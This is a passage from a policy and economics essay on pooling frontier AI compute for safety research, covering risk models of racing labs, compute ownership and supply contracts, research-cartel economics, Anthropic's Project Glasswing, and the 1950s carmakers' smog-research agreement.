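The formula also uses only the share of compute, not the amount, so it gives a large pool no advantage over a small lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests a version in which the part of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the number of chips installed. Risk at full speed is then 59% instead of 75%, and raising the safety share to 14.5% cuts it by 24 percentage points, compared with 17 under the original formula. The case for very large shared experiments depends on something like this version being true.

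Gan doesn't model duplicated work, but a rough estimate is possible if distinct safety work takes the place of the safety share in the original formula. In the example, the pool keeps all 15 units in safety research:

- If labs already read each other's results, distinct work rises from 9 units to 15. Learning speeds up by 15%, and the risk at unchanged speed falls from 75% to about 68%.
- If labs now share nothing, each goes from the benefit of 5 units to the benefit of 15. Learning speeds up by 37%, and the risk falls to about 57%.

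These gains are surprisingly large for 15 units out of 300, and they depend on Gan's assumption that safety research is very productive. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project estimated a 40% risk under a rule that caps the danger each company may pose, and Gan applies that figure to a pause. If safety research were only half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 94%, and raising the safety share to 14.5% would lower it to 88%. At a quarter of the productivity, the same increase would lower the risk from 98% to 97%.

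### Racing labs give back part of the gain

In Gan's racing model, a lab speeds up until one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.083, from a total of 1.39 at full speed. Better safety research leaves less danger for a delay to avoid, so the lab speeds up further, until a month's delay would again lower the hazard by that much. A 10% rise in safety productivity shrinks this reduction by only 2% at the old pace, but the lab has to speed up a good deal to restore it, because the reduction changes slowly with pace around that point.

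Gan calculates the result for several productivity levels and safety shares. The same formulas give the risk for the two higher shares if speed is unchanged.

| Change in safety research at every lab | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% of compute) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share raised to 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% |
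| 1.25 times as productive | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Safety share raised to 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Twice as productive | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Labs offset between a quarter and a third of the gain. That weakens the case for a safety pool, but a pool that made safety research 1.25 times as productive would still lower the risk by 9 points. By the formula for y, however, achieving that improvement through compute alone would take 2.25 times as much safety compute, or about 34 units in the three-lab example, where the labs now use 15.

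A pool could also make safety research less productive, for instance if members dropped promising work to agree on a common agenda. In the model, if productivity falls by a quarter and labs keep the same speed, the risk is 86%. But the labs respond by racing at the maximum research share, which raises the risk to 89%.

Extra safety research lowers risk much less if labs have already agreed to slow down. Under a common rule on research shares, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 1.7 percentage points, from 5.8% to 4.1%. Without a rule, the same increase lowers it by 21 percentage points. On these figures, a safety pool is most useful when labs can't agree to slow down, though it reduces risk far less than such an agreement would.

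The size of the offset is doubtful. In the model, racing labs with a 25% safety share put the other 75% of their compute into capability research and leave none for serving customers. Real labs need customer revenue, which the model omits, so they would probably speed up less. On the other hand, Gan imposes the safety share on every lab. A real lab could respond to a pool by cutting its own safety work, and the risk would then fall by less than the table implies.

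### Customers or capability research

If labs want more safety compute than they save by not duplicating work, they have to take it from serving customers or from developing new capabilities. Gan's paper on allocation compares these two sources for a single lab that starts with the same split of compute as labs A, B and C. In the paper, a regulator sets the shares and tries to minimise risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new level of capability arrives.

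Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays new models by about three days at the end of the takeoff period, whereas taking compute from customers doesn't delay them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from research cuts cumulative hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

Customers lose service either way. If they give up the compute, they lose it directly. If research gives it up, they wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that capability research will release once it has finished. This second wait is costly only if the released compute can serve them. Gan therefore compares how much hazard each source removes per unit of service lost:

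| Share of compute serving customers after the takeoff period | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | If capability research gives up compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the released compute can serve them) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of it can) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would have more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period, and sacrifices more if their share would be smaller.

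The threshold assumes that the regulator will give up 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. It also assumes that quadrupling a service only doubles its value to customers. A regulator willing to give up more than about 30% should take compute from research even if all the released compute could serve customers, because by that point customers have so little left that each further unit is very valuable to them.

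With the 11.5% limit, compute taken from customer service can support a constant safety share of 14.8%, which lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Using more of that compute early lowers the risk further, because knowledge gained early protects every later stage and the service given up is worth less when models are weaker and chips scarcer. A safety share of 26% for roughly the first year, followed by a return to 5%, brings the risk to 52%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the share in steps. It cuts the risk to 51%, or to 14% if the risk at full speed is 25%. Taking compute from capability research as well lowers the 51% by less than a percentage point.

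These figures don't account for any offset from racing. Gan's regulator holds capability research at 50%, and a 12-month limit on delays represents rivals who might overtake the lab. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued, starting at its full final rate and falling only as safety knowledge grew, a constant safety share of 14.5% would still leave a 99% risk.

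The advice to start early applies to a pool. If labs spent the first year of the takeoff period negotiating who contributes what, they would miss most of the months when extra compute goes to safety under Gan's schedule.

### What the labs' own accounts suggest

Gan's answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. If research uses more than 64%, taking safety compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, regardless of how much compute could serve customers later. Research has diminishing returns, so losing one percentage point of compute delays it less when its share is large. (The 63.5% threshold refers instead to the share of compute that customers would have after the takeoff period.)

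Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, as Gan reports it, suggests that at least one lab may be past this point. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% covers free users, internal use and some safety research as well as capability research, so the true research share could be below 64%. The figure also measures spending rather than the number of chips. In 2025 the corresponding figure was at least 62%, just under the 64% line. OpenAI's research and development fell from an estimated three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A pool that asked every member for 10 units might therefore do best to let each lab decide which work to take them from.

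Anthropic's safety research is small by comparison, using about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, according to its own estimate from best-effort labels. That is close to the 5% of all compute that Gan assumes, but one week at one company is weak evidence about the industry. Anthropic may not have a much better figure, because it plans its compute as one pool and doesn't assess it workload by workload.

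Publication counts don't fill the gap. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the published output of three companies and finds a falling safety share at Anthropic, but acknowledges that it counts every publication equally, whatever effort went into it. A commenter on the paper sees a worse problem in how little labs publish of their work on frontier language models, which hides most of the total needed to calculate a safety share. Google DeepMind's share looks lower partly because the company publishes a lot of other science.

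In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. His complaint is some evidence that a shortage of chips limits safety research, at least for work that needs large models. It also suggests that a lab's promise to itself can be weak when other teams want the same chips. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so its safety researchers presumably face the same competition. In a shared pool, the other members would at least have a reason to notice if a lab failed to contribute.

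### Safety work that makes models more capable

The main objection to a safety pool is that safety research can also advance capabilities. According to OpenAI's report on the 2025 testing exercise, reasoning improved both safety and capabilities. If a pool's findings made every member's models more capable, the dangerous stages could arrive sooner.

Gan supposes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. If the safety share is 14.5% and the extra safety compute is taken from customers, this raises the risk from 58.1% to 58.7%. Even if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability research does, the same formula would end the takeoff period less than a month sooner. The effect is small because labs already put ten times as much compute into capability research. If the extra safety compute came from capability research instead,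 capability progress would still slow, but by less than if safety compute didn't advance capability.

This is more reassuring about ordinary research than about rare discoveries. Gan ties the overlap to the amount of compute, but a single safety technique that made models much more useful could matter more than years of routine testing. A pool would deliver that technique to every member at once, so at least no member would gain a lead over the others, but labs outside the pool might hurry to catch up.

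Researchers disagree about how closely safety research is linked to capability research. *Does Progress in AI Safety Require Progress in AI?* describes one position, the "capability-independent safety hypothesis", which holds that researchers can do much of the important safety work with theory or with old, small models such as GPT-2, and that capability research contributes little to safety. If that is right, a safety pool is unlikely to speed up capabilities by accident. But it also needs little compute, and labs could get most of the benefit by sharing results and hiring more researchers. Pooled chips are most useful for experiments on large, recent models, where findings are more likely to help with capabilities too. The best projects for a pool, such as tests for deception or attempts to break safeguards, would need these models but mainly reveal their faults.

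### What happens if labs can redirect the chips

When a pool takes over some of a lab's safety work, the lab can move the freed chips to capability research, even if the two kinds of work have nothing in common. The effect is similar to that of cheaper compute, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies in a setting where labs decide for themselves how to use it.

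In their model, competing labs buy compute at a price and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a lab's chance of winning, and a disaster costs everyone. Performance and safety follow

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, and s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each task, and α and β how strongly each responds to compute. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. It could be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

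If a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when two identical labs choose their own spending. Cheaper compute makes them less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β, because the risk added by better performance then outweighs the protection added by more safety.

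Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite some early evidence that safety improves with compute on certain benchmarks, but acknowledge that researchers have studied this far less than the growth of performance. They checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values rather than proving them mathematically.

Their model suggests that giving labs general-purpose compute in the name of safety can raise risk, even if it helps smaller labs, as Felstead hopes. If θ is fairly high, subsidizing the weaker lab narrows the gap between the two labs, and both cut corners to get ahead. Subsidizing the stronger lab is safer because it relieves some of the pressure on the leader. If θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is safest. If θ is low and each lab can cause a disaster independently, subsidizing the weaker lab is the better choice because that lab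 is then less tempted to cut corners to keep up.

Favouring the more careful lab doesn't reliably lower risk either. It helps if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs' views differ only somewhat, the subsidy often raises risk, because it makes the careful lab a stronger competitor and the rival may cut safety by more than the careful lab adds.

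A large enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that labs benefit from better performance only by being more likely to win. This works because the other labs can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can put its cheap compute into safety.

A safety pool can avoid much of this trouble by giving its members findings, tests and access to joint experiments instead of chips they can use as they please. Each lab could still cut the safety work it does alone. In the three-lab example, if each lab gave the pool 5 new units and then moved the 5 it had been using for its own safety work into capability research, the total in safety would still be 15. The only safety gain would come from less duplicated work, and the labs would train stronger models a little faster.

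## How a pool can create market power

Labs that might pool their work already buy compute from rivals and share some investors. A pool would add to these ties in a market that few firms can enter. The harm a pool could do depends on how much a new firm must spend to catch up, and on which chips, findings and customers the members could keep from that firm.

### Why so few firms build frontier models

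A frontier model is expensive to develop, but once a lab has trained one, it can run as many copies as it has chips for and pays only for the computing time each further answer uses. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two.

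Suppose developing a model costs $10 billion, and running it for every customer costs another $10 billion however many firms share the work. A single firm spends $20 billion, so it breaks even if it earns $10 billion from each half of the customers. Two firms that each develop a model and serve half the customers spend $30 billion in total, so each must earn $15 billion from its half to break even.

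The market also tends toward concentration because chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce, early entrants gain an advantage, and one company can build several models more cheaply than several companies can. Vipra and Korinek worried that the leading firms would extend their power into products built on their models. But they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, and thought concentration might lead producers to give more weight to safety risks.

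Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that development costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare this with roughly $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. On those figures, several firms can afford their own models.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib estimate that such followers are about six months behind the leaders.

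Their comparison understates the cost of leading, because the final training run is only part of a lab's research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Gan's reading of the company's accounts suggests that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that. If so, at least $6.5 billion went to everything else, including free users.

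A follower can skip many of the leading labs' experiments because it can learn what works from published results and released models. Getting just behind the frontier is therefore much cheaper than reaching it. A pool of leading labs would have market power over customers who will pay a lot for the latest six months of progress, and much less over everyone else.

### Who uses the chips, and who owns them

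Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. A new lab can't leave them out of its budget. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
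| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs that have been discussing safety cooperation, used about 4.5 million between them. That is 74% of the five developers' total, though the share would be lower if the table included Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, on its central assumption, that 16 million were running worldwide, which puts the three labs' share at only about 28%. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers and other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media. A full pool of the three would dominate American frontier development without controlling most of the world's AI chips. A fourth lab could still try to outbid other users for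 the remainder.

That may become harder. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, Anthropic's probably faster, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if the two labs together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing fourfold a year, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Supply was already tight in May 2026, when an hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year.

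Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and mainly rent from cloud companies. Two of the five owners, Google and Meta, also run frontier labs. Google rents chips to competing labs, including Anthropic. Meta uses its chips for its own lab and products, and rents additional chips from cloud companies.

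### Rivals that supply and own one another

Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion for compute by the end of 2033, however much capacity it uses. It must also pay Amazon at least $110 billion over a period that runs into 2036, and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. The three companies also resell its Claude models, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

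Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, and were projected to hold 14.7% and 13.7% after its share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

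A company with non-voting shares in a rival can't tell the rival what to charge, but it has less reason to compete with it. If a customer who earns Google $100 in profit switches to Anthropic, and Anthropic makes the same profit, a 13.7% stake returns about $14 of it to Google. Google may also earn money by renting Anthropic the chips it uses. These interests also give Google a reason to keep Anthropic in business, so the ties can help competition as well as weaken it.

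SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, has become another compute supplier. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's compute under contracts that run into 2029, paying about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for around $920 million a month, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*.

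These are sales, so each lab still decides what to do with the chips it rents. But SpaceX could cut off a large amount of a competitor's compute with three months' notice. Doing so would lose SpaceX a lot of revenue, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A pool that bought compute for several labs could give them more bargaining power, because they could withdraw their business together.

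### Joint research in a market with two firms

A pool's effect on research depends on how much each firm's findings help its rivals. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled this in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to sell. A firm's research lowers its cost of making each unit, and a share β of that saving, called the spillover, also reaches the other firm without payment.

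Suppose two firms sell in a market where the price is P = 80 − Q, and Q is their total output. Before any research, each unit costs 20 to make. If firm 1 does an amount x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls to 20 − x₁ − βx₂. A firm that does an amount x of research pays 2x² for it, so each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

1. Once the research is done, each firm sells the amount that earns it most, given what the other sells. Firm 1 sells (60 + (2−β)x₁ + (2β−1)x₂)/3.
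2. Firm 2's research affects firm 1 through the term (2β−1)x₂. It lowers firm 1's costs, but it also makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. The two effects cancel when β is one half.
3. If each firm chooses its own research, it does 60(2−β)/(18 − (2−β)(1+β)).
4. If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit but still compete on sales, each does 60(1+β)/(18 − (1+β)²). This is more than before only if 1+β is greater than 2−β, or β is greater than one half.
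5. If they fix their output together as well, each does 60(1+β)/(16 − (1+β)²).

When β is high, a firm deciding alone ignores how much its research helps its rival, so it does too little for their joint interest. When β is low, its research mostly takes business from the rival, so two firms deciding together will agree to do less.

| Spillover | What the firms decide together | Research per firm | Total output | Price | Benefit to customers and firms |
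|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nothing | 4.55 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 1,983 |
| 0.8 | Research | 7.32 | 48.8 | 31.2 | 2,165 |
| 0.8 | Research and output | 8.46 | 37.6 | 42.4 | 1,836 |
| 0.2 | Nothing | 6.82 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 1,880 |
| 0.2 | Research | 4.35 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 1,815 |
| 0.2 | Research and output | 4.95 | 33.0 | 47.0 | 1,532 |

At a spillover of 0.8, firms that also fix their output do the most research, but their customers fare worst. Unit cost falls to 4.8 while the price rises to 42.4. A pool could therefore show a growing research budget and falling costs while overcharging its customers.

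Widely useful safety findings resemble the high-spillover case. If lab A publishes a reliable test for deception, labs B and C can use it too, so A gains little advantage over them. A secret training method is closer to the low-spillover case while it stays secret. On this reading, a safety pool should lead to more safety research, and a joint budget for capability research should lead to less capability research.

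The comparison is weaker for safety research. In the model, research pays for itself by lowering costs, but much safety research protects people who never buy anything from the lab. Two labs maximising their joint profit have no commercial reason to do more of this kind of research, however high the spillover. They would have a reason to fund work that customers notice, such as making AI models harder to trick, or work that prevents accidents costly to the members.

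The effect on capability research is also uncertain, because nobody has measured β for frontier labs. If followers are only six months behind, capability findings do reach rivals after a delay. If β is above one half for some kinds of capability research, a joint budget would increase that research, which would benefit customers but bring dangerous models sooner.

### Sharing findings and setting budgets are different decisions

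The firms in the table decide on their research together, but the spillover between them stays the same. A shared-research pool would increase the spillover, because its members give each other their findings. The same formulas can show the effect of raising the spillover, β, from 0.2 to 1.

If the two firms share everything but still set their own budgets, each firm cuts its research from 6.82 to 3.75 because it can use the other's work for free. But each firm now gets the full benefit of both research programmes, so its unit cost still falls by 7.5, compared with 8.2 before, and the price rises only from 34.5 to 35.

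If the firms share everything and set their budgets together, research rises to 8.57 each and the price falls to 28.6. This is the best result so far for customers, but it also involves the most research, which will worry anyone who thinks capability research is moving too fast. Complete sharing also slowed labs down in Gan's model, but here a joint budget removes that restraint. However, the firms in this example face no danger from their research. Labs that took the danger to themselves into account might agree on a smaller budget.

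### When less research is a gain

At β = 0.2, the two firms cut research by 36% when they decide on it together. Economists ordinarily treat this drop as a loss, and it is the standard objection to letting competitors agree on how much to innovate. Customers lose 88 from higher prices and lower sales, the firms gain 22 in profit, and the total falls by 65, or about 3.5% (figures are rounded).

The calculation leaves out any harm from the research itself. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the whole benefit in the table and has a 10% chance of happening. Cutting research then leaves people better off if it lowers that chance below about 6.8%. If the chance starts at 75%, as in Gan's main calibration, it only has to fall below about 74.1%. A real catastrophe would also harm people outside this market, so even smaller reductions in risk could justify the cut.

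But the danger doesn't make every restriction beneficial. When the firms also fix their output, research at β = 0.2 rises from 4.35 to 4.95, while customers lose far more. Customers would pay a cartel's prices for slightly faster development. Safety might justify restricting capability research, but not restricting sales of a model that is already safe to use.

### Exchanged plans and joint orders

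Firms that meet to run a research pool can end up fixing output or prices, even if they didn't plan to at the start. At a spillover of 0.8, each of two firms earns 488 if they only do research together and 564 if they also limit their sales. Such an agreement is hard to keep because each firm can gain by cheating. If one firm raises its output while the other holds back, the cheater earns 653 and the other earns 387. The agreement is much more likely to last if each firm can see what the other is doing and has a way to punish cheating.

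A compute pool could give labs both information about each other's plans and a way to punish a lab that undercuts the others. In the three-lab example, suppose lab A asks to delay contributing its 10 units because it needs them for a training run that ends in March. Labs B and C now know roughly when A will have a new model and how large it may be. They could put off a price cut until then, or skip it if A has no new model coming. If A undercut them anyway, they could threaten to exclude it from the next round of findings.

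Labs already publish many of their prices, so members would learn little about prices from a pool. Future capacity, training schedules and release dates are more sensitive, and it is hard to run a shared cluster without disclosing some of them. A safety pool needs information about when chips will be free, but not about how members use the chips they keep outside it.

Buying chips together raises a different problem, because the labs would order fewer chips to hold down the price. Suppose each of three labs is about to order 100 chips, and every extra chip ordered raises the price of all of them by $1. If lab A orders one more, each lab pays about $100 more for the chips it already wanted. When A buys on its own, it ignores the extra $200 that the other two labs pay. If the labs bought together, they would count the whole $300 when deciding whether to order the extra chip.

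If the labs bought chips as a group, they would pay less and might pass some of the saving on to customers. Chip makers would have less reason to build new factories, so the labs would have less compute for every purpose. That slower growth in compute would be an economic loss but possibly a gain for safety. A large buying group might also be a useful counterweight to a dominant chip seller, since individual labs are too small to play that role.

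Joint buying also makes members' costs more alike. Anthropic spent the equivalent of 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Labs that bought all their compute on the same terms would know a large part of each other's costs, which would make it easier to settle on a common price.

### Shutting out a fourth lab

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers that they need to compete. Adding a third firm to the example shows why members might want this. Suppose two firms have done research together at a spillover of 0.8, which brought their unit cost down to 6.8. An outsider has done no research, so its unit cost is still 20.

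| The outsider's access | Price | Outsider's sales | Each member's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 28.4 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| All the findings | 25.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The table holds the members' research fixed, so it shows only what access is worth once the findings exist. Excluding the outsider raises the price by 3.3 and cuts the outsider's sales by more than half. Before research costs, each member earns 131 more than it would if the pool admitted the outsider. If members had to share everything for free, they might do less research. Some exclusion is therefore most justified for findings that members wouldn't otherwise fund, and least justified for safety findings that a careless outsider badly needs.

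Chips can serve the same purpose. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rental prices are rising for large connected clusters and falling for allocations of fewer than about 5,000 chips. He sells this capacity, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, a small safety team can find chips fairly easily, but a lab trying to train a frontier model needs the large clusters, which are the part of the market that a pool could most easily buy up.

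Incumbents can also raise rivals' costs through safety thresholds. Suppose the members agree that no lab should release a model until it has passed tests that take 3 units of compute. The tests would use 3% of the compute of a lab with 100 units, but 15% of the compute of a lab with 20. Members could also design the tests around their own training methods, so that an equally safe model built differently would fail. AI Central makes the general point that a company that helps set a threshold influences when a competitor's model can clear it.

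Aidan Gomez of Cohere has raised the same suspicion about the leading labs' calls for stricter safety. That suspicion doesn't justify easier tests for small labs, because a small lab's model could do as much damage as a large lab's if both can help someone make a weapon. The way to tell a safety threshold from a barrier to entry is to check whether the test measures danger, whether outsiders can take it on the same terms as members, and whether members ever fail it.

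A pool can also reduce the number of separate attempts at a problem. If three labs try different methods, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. A pool that put all its resources into one method would have to more than double that method's chance of success to do as well. The pool could fund all three methods, but the same people would choose them, and their blind spots may affect all three choices. This applies to safety research as much as to new products. Vipra and Korinek raise a related concern that if much of the economy depends on one model, a single flaw can cause simultaneous failures wherever it is used.

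### Project Glasswing and the question of access

In 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies with exclusive access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of security flaws in one day, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that it could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Attackers could have used it to cripple power grids, banks and other critical systems. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave it to companies that maintain important software, to let them find and fix the flaws first.

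Madhavi Singh set out the case against the arrangement in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (2026). The project's members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Google can use Anthropic's model to secure its browser while companies with competing products wait, and CrowdStrike has access that smaller security firms lack. Once Anthropic releases the model more widely, the excluded companies may be more exposed to attack than the members and may lose customers as a result.

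Singh also objects that members share technical information and best practices, which could align their behaviour in ways that weaken competition with outsiders. Google is a member even though it develops its own frontier models, while OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are absent. Singh supposes that Anthropic didn't regard those three as running critical infrastructure, but finds no clear account of how it decided.

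Anthropic's rationale for limiting the group is that every additional user gives attackers another chance to get hold of the model, and that a fix is most useful before attackers know about the flaw. Many outsiders also benefit without joining, as in the high-spillover case, because a repaired operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it. But the benefit doesn't reach a company whose own software nobody has scanned.

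The security rationale is weaker for the choice of members. It supports admitting companies that can keep the model safe and whose failure would harm many people, but not admitting one security firm and refusing an equally trustworthy competitor. Singh recalls that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 and that the large-scale harm it feared didn't follow, but she accepts that advanced models pose undeniable security risks. One false alarm about a much weaker model is little evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of this one.

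In Glasswing, unlike in the three pools, one lab supplied the model, and the members contributed neither frontier chips nor training methods. It shows that exclusive access to a safety tool can become a commercial advantage even when nobody shares anything meant for commercial use. A safety pool would face the same complaint if it kept its tests and fixes for members. The complaint would be much weaker if outsiders got the fixes promptly and could ask for scans of their own software, even without access to the model.

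### The case for leaving some market power alone

Goldstein and Salib think some market power in AI could be good for customers. A firm has little reason to innovate if it expects rivals to copy its work immediately, or if it has no rivals. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, for the idea that innovation is greatest between these extremes. About four firms lead the AI market at any time. These firms may earn high profits from a new model, but followers soon offer something nearly as good for little or nothing, so the leaders have to innovate again.

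Prices support part of this account. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million units of input text, while the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost $1.25. New firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, also went on to lead the market, although Google had looked like the obvious winner in 2017. Goldstein and Salib add that labs now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Having more users and more of their data therefore gives a lab less of an advantage than it gives a social network.

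The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to act before one firm dominates. Their proposals include regulated prices and services, public funding for competitors and a publicly owned alternative. They argue that waiting allows harm to build up and leaves regulators facing a richer and more powerful opponent. Goldstein and Salib, who are mainly responding to them, argue that regulators would have to predict which research will succeed, and that nobody can do this well. They would let many companies make large bets and accept that most will fail.

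That reply is a persuasive argument against fixing prices and quality in a fast-changing market. It also counts against a full pool, which would replace several companies' bets with one organisation's decisions, and it gives little support to a shared-research pool that withholds its findings from outsiders. The market power that Goldstein and Salib defend comes from being a few months ahead and disappears when followers catch up. Labs that agreed to coordinate releases or deny followers chips could make that power last much longer.

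Their case is weakest on compute, which they deliberately set aside. They acknowledge that the markets for chips and cloud services look more concentrated than the market for models. The new firms that overtook Google relied on money and data centres from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A follower needs fewer chips than a leader but still depends on suppliers for them. Vipra and Korinek's concern about firms that control several stages of production therefore still holds, even if their claim about natural monopoly proves too strong.

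Goldstein and Salib also leave catastrophic risk out of their analysis, although they are sympathetic to the concern. They value high profits because these make labs innovate faster. In Gan's model, labs hurry because there is a prize for leading the market. The temporary profits that Goldstein and Salib want to protect could therefore increase the danger, and so could an antimonopoly policy that brought in more labs to compete for those profits.

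## What earlier industry research pools did

No pool of frontier AI compute has a track record, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The closest cautionary example is American carmakers, who pooled research on a public danger that their customers wouldn't pay to remove.

### The carmakers' agreement on smog

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car fumes. California officials pressed the industry to reduce these fumes. The Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99% of American cars, trucks and buses, put a committee of engineers in charge of the whole industry's work on the problem.

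On 1 July 1955 the manufacturers signed an agreement that let each of them use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties. They also agreed to exchange technical data through the association. Manuel Real, the federal judge who later heard a series of lawsuits over the arrangement, wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that no company could publish its data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed. Any member could therefore stop a more willing one from releasing its data or device.

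The companies had a reason to use it, because pollution controls made cars more expensive without making them faster or better looking. In May 1971 a congressman published a document in the Congressional Record (1971) that his sources described as a confidential Justice Department memo. It quotes a General Motors fuels researcher who thought that only a law requiring exhaust controls could make them profitable. It also cites a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont, who reported in 1960 that the carmakers would avoid fitting the controls unless California required them. A manufacturer that moved first would have borne the cost alone and shown regulators that its rivals could do the same.

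### What the government alleged

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. Fifteen states repeated the charges the next year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) gives the details:

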